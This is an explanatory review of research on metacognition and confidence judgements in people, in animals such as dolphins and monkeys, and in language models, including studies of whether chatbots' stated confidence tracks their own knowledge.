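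So people who did the same task under the same conditions seem to have arrived at their confidence in different ways. Anyone who claims that an animal or a language model "does it as people do" would have to specify which people. The visible-features model also resembles agent B in the quiz, because an observer could count the dots as easily as the participant can. For the seven people this model fitted best, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat less well than it did for the others, but still well enough to make them look as if they were monitoring their own perception.

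Other comparisons have had mixed results. Locke and colleagues report that Li and Ma found most support for a probability-based model in a task with three options, where confidence seemed to depend on how much more probable the best answer was than the second best. But Lisi and colleagues found that a model with a few discrete levels of evidence did better than one based on a calculated probability.

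A study designed to separate models can also fail to distinguish some of them. Rong and Peters used simulation to pick three combinations of stimuli, then tested them online. They recruited 127 students but excluded 96 for poor performance, which left 31. One of their four models fitted clearly worse than the rest. The other three did not differ significantly in fit, although one of them uses only the amount of evidence for the chosen answer and calculates no probability.

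The fitting method identified the correct model in 97% of simulated cases, so a weak method does not explain this result. The students may have been too unreliable. They were right only 42% to 43% of the time on the two harder combinations, where guessing would have given 33%. Rong and Peters had searched for the best combinations assuming much less perceptual noise than the students had, and noise tends to make models harder to tell apart. Experimenters who plan a comparison by simulation therefore need realistic estimates of how noisy their participants will be.

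### Noticing one's own mistakes

The models compared so far mostly take confidence from the signal that produced the answer. Fleming and Daw (2017) call these first-order models. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a further evaluation of the answer, which may use different information from the choice itself. Second-order models are closer to Nelson and Narens's picture, in which one level of the mind receives information about another.

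The two kinds of model differ in whether they allow a person to notice her own errors. In a simple first-order model with two options, she chooses whichever answer her signal makes more likely, so her confidence in that answer can't fall below 50%. But people sometimes press a button and know at once that it was the wrong one.

A second-order model allows for this. Suppose that in the dots task, with a drift strength and noise of 1, she uses one signal to choose and has a separate signal, with its own noise, for judging that choice. The first signal is slightly above zero, so she answers "up". The second is −1, which on its own would make upward drift only 12% likely. But she also knows that she chose "up", which she does on 84% of upward trials and 16% of downward ones. Her choice is therefore evidence of upward drift and raises the probability to 42%, so she now thinks she was probably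 wrong.

The calculation treats a person's action as evidence about the signal that another part of their mind registered. If the noise in the two signals is strongly correlated, the second signal adds little, and if the signals are identical, the model becomes a first-order model.

Error detection rules out the simplest first-order models, but there is another explanation for it. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) uses a single stream of evidence for both the choice and the confidence in it, as in the diffusion model. The standard version of that model has difficulty explaining why confidence varies. A choice always occurs when the evidence reaches the same bound, so confidence based only on the amount of evidence at that moment would be the same every time.

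One solution is to let evidence continue to arrive after the choice. If the evidence reached the bound for "up" but then fell below zero, the person would realise her mistake without a second signal. Another is to let confidence also depend on the time taken, as in the low-dimensional model. Calder-Travis and colleagues built several models that combined these ideas and tested them in a new, preregistered experiment. The results favoured models in which confidence reflects the strength of the evidence minus a penalty for time, though the penalty was not perfectly suited to the task. Some of the models fitted the confidence data very well.

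They also argue that two separate streams would be inefficient, since the brain would gather evidence about the same thing twice and could do better by averaging the two. This is a reason to expect a single stream, but brains may not be that efficient, and the good fit of single-stream models doesn't rule out a second-order model that nobody fitted to the same data. To separate the two accounts, experimenters need to control what information reaches a person after she chooses. If people detect errors using later evidence, cutting it off should prevent them from noticing their mistakes, whereas a second signal present from the start could still reveal them.

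Many calibration experiments cannot help answer this question because their confidence scale starts at 50%. A participant who realises that she has just made a mistake can only report that she was guessing. The resulting curve therefore cannot show participants detecting their own errors, which would be the strongest evidence against a simple first-order process.

### What meta-d′ assumes

Meta-d′ is meant to correct for the difficulty of the task. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of stimulus apart. In the dots task, upward and downward drift produce measurements with different averages, and d′ is the difference between those averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the averages are +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 2.

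A person's meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's confidence does. The ideal observer bases its confidence on the same signal as its choice and loses none of that signal. Researchers divide meta-d′ by the person's actual d′.

If someone has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, and their confidence uses less information than their choices do. The ratio is useful because it corrects for task performance. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of schizophrenia studies in which the supposed deficit in metacognition appeared only in studies that had not controlled for patients' performance on the task itself.

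But the ideal observer is a first-order model. The ratio compares a person with that model and does not test whether she works the same way. Guggenmos explains that if further noise enters between her choice and her report, the ratio no longer removes the effect of task performance. The same amount of extra noise obscures a weak signal more than a strong one, so the ratio can change with difficulty even if her metacognition has not changed. A second signal or late evidence can push the ratio above 1, because her confidence then uses information that her choice did not. Two people could also have the same ratio for different reasons. One might read her own evidence imprecisely, while the other uses the rating scale carelessly. The ratios that Servajean and Servajean calculated for GPT-5 and two other language models depend on the same ideal observer.

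Adler and Ma did not use meta-d′. Studies that rely on it often use just two kinds of stimulus, whereas theirs varied both the tilt and the clarity of the patterns, which gave them more detailed data for testing models. Guggenmos recommends replacing the ratio with an explicit model of each step from stimulus to confidence report. His own model has separate settings for noise and bias, and it assumes that extra noise comes mainly from either reading out the evidence or reporting confidence. His estimates of this noise did not depend on how well people did the task, but their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions that confidence comes from the evidence behind the choice and that nobody reports having made an error.

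## What did the dispute over metacognition in animals show?

Animals can't rate their confidence in percentages, but an experimenter can let them refuse a question. In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues tried this with a bottlenosed dolphin, in what Hampton describes as the first report of metacognition in a nonhuman species. Researchers still disagree about what such results show, and their dispute is the longest-running test of whether matching data imply a shared process.

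The dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. The lower tones went down to 1,200 Hz, so some were easy to tell from 2,100 Hz and others nearly impossible. Once he had learned the task, the experimenters added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) report in *Animal Metacognition* that he used it most when the tone was 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone, which was close to the smallest difference he could hear. He also slowed down and wavered near that limit, whereas for easy tones he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics.

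In a 1997 experiment, Smith's group then compared two rhesus monkeys with six people. The participants judged whether two rectangles contained equally dense patterns of lit pixels, and they could decline any pair. Both species declined most often when the densities were just different enough to cause doubt, and their response profiles correlated at 0.98. People who do such tasks say they decline because they are aware of being unsure, as Carruthers and Williams acknowledge in *Comparative Metacognition* (2019). The argument from matching curves, applied here to refusals instead of percentages, was that if awareness of uncertainty produces the human profile, it probably produces the monkeys' profile too.

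A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds. It measures whether two profiles rise and fall together, and it would stay the same if every percentage in one of them were halved. Monkeys and people also find the same pairs hard, so any process that leads to more refusals on harder pairs will make the profiles similar.

### Four reasons to press the third paddle

Hampton accepts that the dolphin showed metacognition in a broad sense, because it took easy tests and avoided hard ones. But he describes four mechanisms that could have produced this behaviour.

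| Mechanism | Why the dolphin declines | Control that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues | It has learned that tones of a certain pitch rarely bring food | New stimuli or conditions, with no chance to relearn |
| Behavioural cues | It has learned that its own hesitation goes with failure | A choice before the test appears |
| Response competition | It has no strong urge to press either of the other paddles | A choice before or after the test, not during it |
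| Introspection | It senses its own uncertainty | None |

To test whether the dolphin relies on environmental cues, Hampton suggests switching it to a new range of tones, with 3,100 Hz as the high tone and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the low ones. A dolphin that declines when it is unsure should avoid the difficult new tones immediately, while one that has learned to avoid certain pitches would have to learn by trial and error which new ones to avoid.

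Hampton thinks it safer to assume that an animal such as the dolphin wavers because it doesn't know what to do, rather than because it knows it is unsure. It may then learn that wavering tends to precede a penalty. Response competition doesn't even require the animal to learn this. A rat that knows where the food is in a maze goes straight there, while one that doesn't know has time to do other things. Similarly, a dolphin with no clear answer may press the third paddle because nothing else attracts it more.

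No control in the table tests for introspection directly. Hampton argues that because animals can't describe their experience, researchers can only infer introspection by ruling out the alternatives. When he rated a selection of published studies this way, introspection was possible in all of them, but so was at least one other mechanism in most. In a study by Kornell, Son and Terrace, for instance, monkeys bet tokens on each answer after giving it but before learning whether it was right. They bet more on right answers, and still did so when they moved from a perceptual task to a memory task. This excludes environmental cues and response competition. But the monkeys also took longer to give wrong answers and bet less after slow ones, so they could have relied on their own response times in both tasks.

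### Choosing before seeing the test

Hampton rated a study he had published in 2001 as ruling out the most alternative explanations. Two rhesus monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had a memory test in which they had to pick it out. On some trials, they could choose after the wait, but before the test appeared, whether to take it. On other trials, they had to take it. A right answer earned a favourite food, while declining the test always earned a less desirable one.

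The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. Hampton then manipulated their memory. They overwhelmingly declined the test when he showed no picture at the start of a trial, and they declined more often after longer waits.

The monkeys chose before they could answer the test, which rules out response competition and makes it unlikely that they used their own hesitation over the answers. Hampton excludes environmental cues because the monkeys got new pictures every day and also made good choices on trials without a picture. He allows one exception, that a monkey might accept the test because it recognised from its posture or arousal that it had been attentive. For this to explain the trials without a picture, the attentive state would have to begin only when a picture appeared.

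Even if introspection is the best explanation, it could involve quite different processes, and Hampton describes three. A monkey might detect that it has some memory without knowing what the memory is of, retrieve the picture and judge how vivid it is, or recall the occasion on which it saw the picture. His experiment does not show which of these occurred. Seeing the test may also give a monkey more information. Hampton (2019) reports that monkeys' choices improve their accuracy more when made with the test in view than when made beforehand.

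Researchers can also separate private signals from public cues by disrupting memory itself. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes an experiment in which Washburn and colleagues did this with magnetic pulses to a monkey's brain. The monkey still declined the right tests, which Subias and colleagues take to rule out external cues. But the experiment used only one monkey, and the pulses could become a cue unless the experimenter also gives some that leave memory intact.

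### A model that learns what each answer pays

Researchers usually credited an animal with metacognition if it declined more often on harder trials and was more accurate when it could decline than when it couldn't. *Metacognition in animals* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) presents a behavioural economic model that meets both criteria, although it contains only noisy perception and learned payoffs.

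They applied the model to an experiment in which Foote and Crystal presented rats with stimuli lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. One response earned food if the stimulus was shorter than 4 seconds, and another earned food if it was longer. A third response always earned food, but half as much.

1. A stimulus of duration $t$ produces a perceived value $x$, which is normally distributed with mean $\ln t$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
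2. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the stimulus was short is

$$P(\text{short} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{short})\,P(x \mid \text{short})}{P(x)}$$

3. If a right answer earns an amount $A$ of food, the expected payoffs from answering "short" and from declining are

$$Q_{\text{short}}(x) = P(\text{short} \mid x)\,A^c \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_{\text{decline}} = (A/2)^c$$

The payoff from answering "long" has the same form as the one for "short".

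4. The rat makes the response with the highest expected payoff.

To predict how often the rat declines a stimulus of a given duration, the model averages over all the values the rat might perceive:

$$P(\text{decline} \mid t) = \int d(x)\,P(x \mid t)\,dx$$

where $d(x)$ is 1 if declining has the highest payoff at $x$ and 0 otherwise.

The exponent $c$ describes the rat's attitude to risk. If $c$ is 1, twice as much food is worth twice as much to the rat, and it has no reason to decline, because its better answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. If $c$ is below 1, twice as much food is worth less than twice as much, so a guaranteed half portion becomes more attractive. Jozefowiez and colleagues got their best fit with $c$ = 0.46 and $\sigma$ = 0.38. Half the food is then worth 73% as much as the full amount, so the rat declines whenever its better answer has less than a 73%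 chance of being right.

The table shows what the model predicts with these values if all durations between 2 and 8 seconds are equally common on a logarithmic scale.

| Duration | Trials declined | Right when forced to answer | Right when free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 27% | 89% | 96% |
| 3 seconds | 41% | 78% | 88% |
| 3.5 seconds | 49% | 64% | 71% |

The simulated rat meets both criteria. When the real rats were free to decline, their accuracy improved only at the hardest durations, whereas the model predicts an improvement at every duration. They also declined the easiest stimuli more often than the model predicts.

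Whether the model lacks metacognition is debatable. $P(\text{short} \mid x)$ is also the chance that the answer "short" is right, so the simulated rat acts on the same quantity as the probability observer in the dots task. Jozefowiez and colleagues treat this probability as a fact about stimuli and rewards, which an animal could learn from experience without considering its own mind.

The last two columns also show that the model uses a private signal. For a stimulus of 3 seconds, accuracy rises from 78% to 88% when the rat can decline. It rises because the rat's perception of the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and the rat declines when the stimulus seems close to 4 seconds. An observer who knew only that the stimulus lasted 3 seconds could not have picked out the trials on which the rat would be right. Better accuracy at a fixed level of difficulty is therefore evidence that the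 animal has information an observer lacks, but the animal can use that information without representing it as a fact about itself.

The model has more trouble with Hampton's memory test. Jozefowiez and colleagues assumed that memories get noisier over time, and their first version predicted that monkeys would decline more often as the wait got longer, then less often. Hampton's monkeys kept declining more as the wait grew. The model could reproduce this only once it also used the length of the wait as a cue. The monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of waits, but Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that earlier training with two waits could have generalised to the others. They add that one monkey was no more accurate when it could decline on those trials, which suggests that it was using only the length of the wait. But this explanation doesn't obviously cover the trials without a picture,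 on which the monkeys had nothing to remember.

### What the modelling conceded

Smith, Beran and colleagues had already used formal models to test how much such behavioural explanations could account for, in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition* (2008). In their model, each answer is strongest for the stimuli for which it earned the animal a reward, and its strength falls off exponentially as stimuli become less similar to those. Declining has the same strength for all stimuli, and the animal gives the strongest response. Between the two kinds of stimulus, both answers are weaker than declining, so the animal declines. Smith and colleagues conceded in 2009 that such models explain some of the patterns that researchers had interpreted as uncertainty monitoring.

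They did not accept that this settled the matter. A model with cut-offs on a scale would also fit the responses of a person who consciously rated how sure she was, so a good fit can't show that an animal's process is simple. They also argued that an animal that compares two densities or consults its memory is not reacting to a particular unpleasant stimulus.

Jozefowiez and colleagues argued instead that if people respond as the monkeys do, and a model without metacognition explains the monkeys' responses, it might explain people's too. The similarity between the species therefore supports either conclusion, depending on which species' process we think we already know. They also argued that a failure of their own model would not prove that animals have metacognition. That would require a model that includes metacognition and fits the data better.

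### Feedback that arrives late and out of order

In 2006, before the modelling, Smith's group had tried to remove the rewards that an animal could use to learn when to decline. Monkeys judged whether displays were sparse or dense, but got feedback only after a block of several trials. They received all the rewards for that block first, then all the penalties, so they could not tell which responses had been rewarded and which penalized. Declining a trial brought no reward and just moved the monkey on to the next one. One of the two monkeys still declined the trials that were difficult for him.

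His refusals also did not track how often he was right. The displays had 26 levels of density, and the boundary between sparse and dense lay between levels 13 and 14, but he behaved as if it lay at level 9, where he was equally likely to give either answer. He was right on 95% of the trials he attempted at level 6 and only 24% at level 13, yet he declined both equally often. An animal that had learned to avoid whatever brought the most penalties should have declined far more at level 13. Instead, he declined most often at level 9 and less often as the density moved away from that level in either direction.

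Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, extended the method to a series of quite different tasks, with people as well as monkeys. A monkey trained on sparse and dense displays might next have to distinguish short lines from long ones, or round ellipses from flat ones. According to Smith and colleagues' account of the study, the monkeys worked in blocks without direct reinforcement and still declined the most difficult trials. They could not have worked out which lines were hard to classify from what they had learned about pixel density.

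These experiments count against simple cue associations, but delayed feedback doesn't make learning from rewards impossible. In a 2012 paper, Le Pelley used simulations to argue that simple reinforcement learning could explain the monkeys' behaviour. To see how delayed feedback can still be informative, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining scores 0. A monkey that guesses on hard trials loses half a point per guess on average. If it gets only the total for a block of four trials, it can't tell which answer lost it points. But over many blocks, its total will average half a point more when it declines a hard trial than when it guesses. A learner that credits every response with its block's total can pick up this difference, though more slowly than with immediate feedback.

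A model with response strengths might explain the equal refusals at levels 6 and 13, though this learner would not. When the monkey began a new density task, he briefly got immediate feedback on the easiest displays. If he learned the strength of each answer mainly from those displays, the two strengths could have been equal at level 9. He never found out which of his answers in the middle were wrong, so that point would not have moved to the true boundary. He would then have declined most around level 9, if the strength of declining that he had learned in earlier tasks suited the new one.

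Changing the task also does not rule out two of Hampton's other mechanisms. An animal that has learned to decline when it hesitates can do so with lines as well as with pixels. If an animal can decline while the stimulus is in view, it may do so simply because neither answer attracts it strongly.

### Estimates of risk

Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible decisions and do not merely learn by association, but argue that the decisions are about risk, not about the monkeys' own minds. On their account, an animal imagines its options and responds emotionally to the likely results. Faced with a difficult pair of lines, it expects that either answer may lead to a dull wait without food. Declining leads straight to the next trial, so that option feels better. The animal's uncertainty affects its choice, but the animal does not need to be aware of it.

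They give the same explanation for people. When people say they declined because they were unsure, they may be interpreting their behaviour afterwards, which people do readily and often inaccurately. Even if they were aware of their uncertainty when they chose, the uncertainty could have caused the choice without the awareness contributing to it.

Capuchin monkeys provided a test of the risk account. Six capuchins learned to earn a reward by giving a "middle" response to displays of intermediate density, but they hardly ever used a response that let them decline the same displays. When Smith's group lengthened the penalty for an error to 90 seconds, enough time for about 30 trials, five of the six still didn't decline. Smith and colleagues concluded that declining requires more than association, since capuchins are evidently good at association. Carruthers and a colleague suggested instead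 that capuchins tolerate risk better than rhesus monkeys do. With two options, an animal that guesses still wins half the time. In 2016, Beran and colleagues gave capuchins six options, which reduced the chance of a lucky guess to below 20%, and the capuchins declined more often. This supports the risk account, although Subias and colleagues note that the capuchins still declined fairly rarely. The result is also consistent with capuchins noticing their uncertainty but acting on it only when a guess is less likely to succeed.

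Carruthers and Williams also cite a study by Nicholson and colleagues, who gave adults with and without autism an uncertainty task modelled on the monkeys' and a task in which they reported their confidence in words. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the monkeys' task but worse on the verbal one, as Nicholson's team, which included Carruthers, had predicted. Carruthers and Williams infer that the monkeys' task does not require metacognition, but admit that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition. The near-zero correlation is also hard to interpret without knowing how consistently each task measures individual differences, because unreliable measurements can hide a real connection.

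The risk account is harder to separate from metacognition on a memory test. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw it, so they could not judge the risk from how similar the pictures were. If their estimate of risk depended on whether they remembered the picture, it depended on a private signal. Carruthers and Williams can accept this, because they think a metacognitive process must represent another mental process rather than just respond to it. They therefore disagree with Hampton partly over the concept of metacognition, the dispute described earlier.

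In a recent model of how metacognition might evolve, the behaviour and the mathematics could be identical whether the simulated animals were estimating something about themselves or about the world. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024), the animals choose between a guaranteed payoff of 1 and a task that pays $R$ if they succeed. They attempt the task if their estimated chance of success times $R$ exceeds 1, and their "metacognition" is the precision of that estimate. Watson observes that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward, which would less clearly be metacognition.

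Search tasks raise the same question. Chimpanzees and other apes usually look inside tubes before choosing one if they have not seen which contains food, but look less often if they saw someone put it there. When looking takes more effort, they cut back mainly on unnecessary looks, while capuchins also cut back on necessary ones. Smith and others think the animals search selectively because they are aware of not knowing where the food is. Carruthers and Williams think curiosity about where it is could produce the same behavior without the animals thinking about what they know.

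### An illusion that monkeys share with people

Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017), in *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys*, looked for an unusual error that monkeys and humans both make, which would be a more telling match than a shared tendency to decline hard trials. People often judge how well they know something by how easily they take it in, and this can mislead them. In a 2008 experiment by Rhodes and Castel, people thought they had learned words in larger type better than words in smaller type, although type size made no difference to their recall.

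Ferrigno and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a memory test with high-contrast and low-contrast pictures. The monkeys were more confident about the pictures that appeared easier to remember, but the contrast did not affect their accuracy.

This difference in confidence without a difference in accuracy suggests that the monkeys' confidence did not depend only on the strength of their memories. Rewards within the task do not easily explain it either, because the monkeys were right equally often at both levels of contrast and a high bet would have been rewarded equally often at both. But they might have learned elsewhere that clear pictures are easier to recognise, and carried that association into the test. If so, the illusion should fade with enough experience of the task.

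Contrast is also a public cue, since anyone watching the screen can see it. The monkeys might have used it directly or responded to a private signal, such as how easily they processed the picture. An experimenter could try to distinguish these possibilities by making a picture easier to process without changing its appearance, for example by showing it earlier in the session.

The illusion therefore suggests that monkeys and people judge confidence in a similar way, using a shortcut rather than direct access to memory. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A similar basis for judging confidence in monkeys and humans*, point out that most research on animals has tried to rule out everything except introspection, although people themselves sometimes rely on shortcuts. Koriat's work on human memory supports the same objection. If people often judge their knowledge by cues, an animal's use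 of cues does not make it unlike them.

### What researchers now agree on

In their review, Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain how nonhuman primates behave in these experiments, and that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. The evidence is strongest for rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas, which have succeeded in more than one kind of task with suitable controls. Results for capuchins are mixed, and the only lemur study they found had no positive result.

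Researchers have also made progress in ruling out response competition. If an animal declines or searches only because no answer attracts it, a better reward should make it answer sooner. But when apes could win better food in the tube task, they looked inside more often, even when they had already seen where the food was. In another task, which gave no feedback at first, chimpanzees had to walk to a dispenser in time to collect any food they had earned. They set off more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Because they had already answered, walking did not compete with answering, but they could still have relied on how long they had taken to answer.

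Researchers disagree, however, about what the animals' success means. Beran (2019), a member of Smith's group, wrote that there were still important empirical and theoretical obstacles to accepting animal metacognition, as there had been ten years earlier. Watson, writing in the same year as Subias and colleagues, says that associative learning can explain many apparent cases, and assumes for the purposes of the model that the test is valid. Carruthers and Williams agree with Smith's group that associative learning is not enough to explain the results, but deny that the animals represent their own uncertainty.

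Some researchers still infer metacognition from a score. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, four monkeys expressed confidence by wagering time on their answers in a memory task and a perceptual task. To show that macaques are capable of metacognition, the researchers tested whether the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was above zero, and it was for every monkey in both tasks. This is good evidence that the wagers separated right answers from wrong ones. But a monkey that relied on its response time, or on visible features of the display, could also score above zero.

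Subias and colleagues say that results from any existing method could be explained without metacognition. They recommend testing the same species with several methods, each designed to address a different alternative explanation, and comparing the results with computational models of metacognition. Jozefowiez and colleagues had asked for such models fifteen years earlier.

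## Does a language model's stated confidence track its own knowledge?

Language models, like people, can state their confidence as a percentage, whereas monkeys can only decline a test or bet on their answer. Researchers can therefore compare models with people directly, and they often find a rough match. The match is hard to interpret because models learn from human writing, which contains many remarks about how sure someone is and how hard a subject is. A stated confidence of 80% might depend on what the model knows, on how difficult the question looks, or on how confident a person would sound when giving such an answer.

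### People and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gave people and chatbots the same five tasks. Both predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions designed to be hard or impossible to look up. They stated their confidence in each answer. For the sketches and both trivia sets, they also estimated their total score before and after the main round. The table shows averages for the 20 sketches and the first trivia set, which had 22 questions with two options each.

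| Task | Who | Predicted before | Actual score | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| Trivia | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
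| Trivia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Trivia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

ChatGPT-4's confidence was similar to people's before the sketch game but not after it. Its prediction beforehand was very close to theirs, as was its actual score. Afterwards, people lowered their estimate slightly, towards their real score, while ChatGPT-4 raised its estimate by almost three sketches, further from its real score.

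Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but estimated afterwards that it had recognised 14 in 20. Its calibration was very poor, yet its AUROC did not differ significantly from people's. The AUROC estimate is imprecise because it rests on only about 28 right answers in 600.

Across all five tasks, neither the chatbots' nor people's confidence judgments were consistently better. The chatbots' estimates of their total scores were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in seven. Their AUROC was significantly or marginally lower than people's in only four of 28 comparisons.

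Cash and colleagues think the clearest difference between people and chatbots is in learning from experience. People can use what Koriat calls mnemonic cues, such as how hard it felt to come up with an answer. After a task, people's estimates generally improved or stayed about as accurate, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's often got worse. In the university press release *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Oppenheimer as saying that AI "appears not to engage in introspection, at least not skillfully".

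The evidence is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved in both tasks it took part in. People's estimates did not improve in the first trivia game, where they ended up expecting a lower score than they would have got by guessing. Estimating a total score is also a different judgement from rating confidence in a single answer, as Gigerenzer's students showed. A chatbot could have some information about each answer and still fail to combine it into an accurate estimate of the total.

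People and ChatGPT-4 tended to be overconfident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91. But they also tended to recognise the same sketches (0.87), and anyone who is fairly confident about everything will be overconfident about whatever is hard to recognise. The other tasks fit this explanation. In the first trivia game, people and chatbots got different questions right, and their overconfidence did not correlate either. In the second, both accuracy and overconfidence showed moderate to strong correlations. The similar overconfidence may therefore come from shared difficulty, so it is weak evidence about how people or chatbots arrived at their confidence. Cash and colleagues also warn that similar outcomes need not mean similar processes.

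### Confidence that changes too little

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests for the hard-easy effect in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The models answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The human results came from Moore and Healy (2008).

The models showed the effect, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When GPT-4o answered each question and stated its confidence, it got 95% of high-school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3 points. On expert chemistry, it got 35% right, with an ECE of 48.5 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence on the chemistry questions was still above 80%.

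Xu and colleagues infer that models arrive at their confidence by a different mechanism. This is possible, but a flatter curve is weak evidence for it. Random error also flattens a curve, and the models and the people answered different questions because Moore and Healy's questions were not available.

Xu and colleagues then asked the models to look at ten questions and say how many they could answer, without answering any. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE was 16 points with this method, compared with 31 when it answered the ten questions before estimating its score. The method could worsen calibration on easy questions, as it did on college biology, where Llama's ECE rose from 5 points to 17. The models may simply have been less confident before producing any answers, which would improve calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones. But GPT-4o's estimates also followed difficulty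 more closely, which a general drop in confidence would not explain.

In the most telling result, models stated higher confidence when told to imitate an "expert" than a "layman", although their accuracy hardly changed. Giving the character a race, gender or age also shifted their stated confidence in stereotyped ways. So the stated number depends partly on the kind of speaker the model is imitating, much as the robot in Block's thought experiment says what you would say.

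A model may also have information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Before it produces each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every possible option. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared these probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. But the token probability of their answer was significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right.

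### How training can produce calibration

Token probabilities can become calibrated as a by-product of ordinary training. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model can't tell a certain group of questions apart, and the answer is A in 70% of them. If it gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

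$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p).$$

The penalty is 0.69 for $p$ = 0.5, 0.61 for $p$ = 0.7 and 0.76 for $p$ = 0.9. It is lowest at the true frequency, 0.7, so training pushes the model towards that value, and nothing in the calculation requires the model to monitor itself.

Two early studies from 2022 made calibration a standard topic in research on language models. Cash et al. write that Kadavath et al. found that models' internal probabilities predicted their accuracy fairly well, and that Lin et al. were among the first to report that models could also express well-calibrated confidence in words.

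Developers can train a model's stated percentages directly. They could have the model answer thousands of questions, work out how often it is right on each type, and train it to state that percentage. The trained model would resemble agent B in the quiz.

Other kinds of training can make calibration worse. Many recent models learn to reason by trial and error and are rewarded for each right answer. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting of Pareto AI point out that if a wrong answer and an admission of uncertainty both get no reward, guessing confidently is always the better choice.

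### Is the more confident model the one that does better?

Moran and Whiting tested whether language models have "individuated" metacognition, meaning that a model can judge its own ability on a particular question, without trying to answer it, better than shared information would allow. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question before attempting it. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, several academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

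Moran and Whiting first tested whether the models agreed about which questions were hard. An ordinary correlation can understate this agreement when some models answer yes more readily than others. Suppose one model answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and another answers yes to only 20, all among those 80. The two could rank the questions identically and differ only in how easy a question must be before they answer yes, yet the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.25. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no comes from a continuous signal with a cut-off and estimates how closely the underlying signals agree. In this example, it would be close to 1.

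They then used factor analysis to see how few underlying scales could account for the correlations. On the general-knowledge questions, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models differed mainly in their cut-offs on this common scale of difficulty. The pattern was weaker for academic subjects and law, and the analysis found no single clear scale for mathematics and programming.

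The common scale predicted success only to a limited extent. On the general-knowledge questions, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale for performance, but only at 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed or performed alike. The models' confidence seems to separate questions that are trivial for language models in general from those that are hopeless, but to indicate much less about the questions in between.

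Their main test compares two models at a time. If Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, does Claude do better on that question? To see why this is informative, write model A's confidence on question $q$ as a part $s(q)$ that all models share plus a part $u_A(q)$ of its own. For two models,

$$c_A(q) - c_B(q) = u_A(q) - u_B(q).$$

The shared part cancels out. If what remains reflects each model's own knowledge, the more confident model should tend to do better.

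The models' stated confidence hardly tracked their own knowledge. Moran and Whiting measured the association with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if differences in confidence between models are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they match perfectly. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. Differences in overall accuracy could explain even this small association, since a weak model that always reports low confidence and a strong one that always reports high confidence would produce it without judging any particular question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the association disappeared on all but one benchmark.

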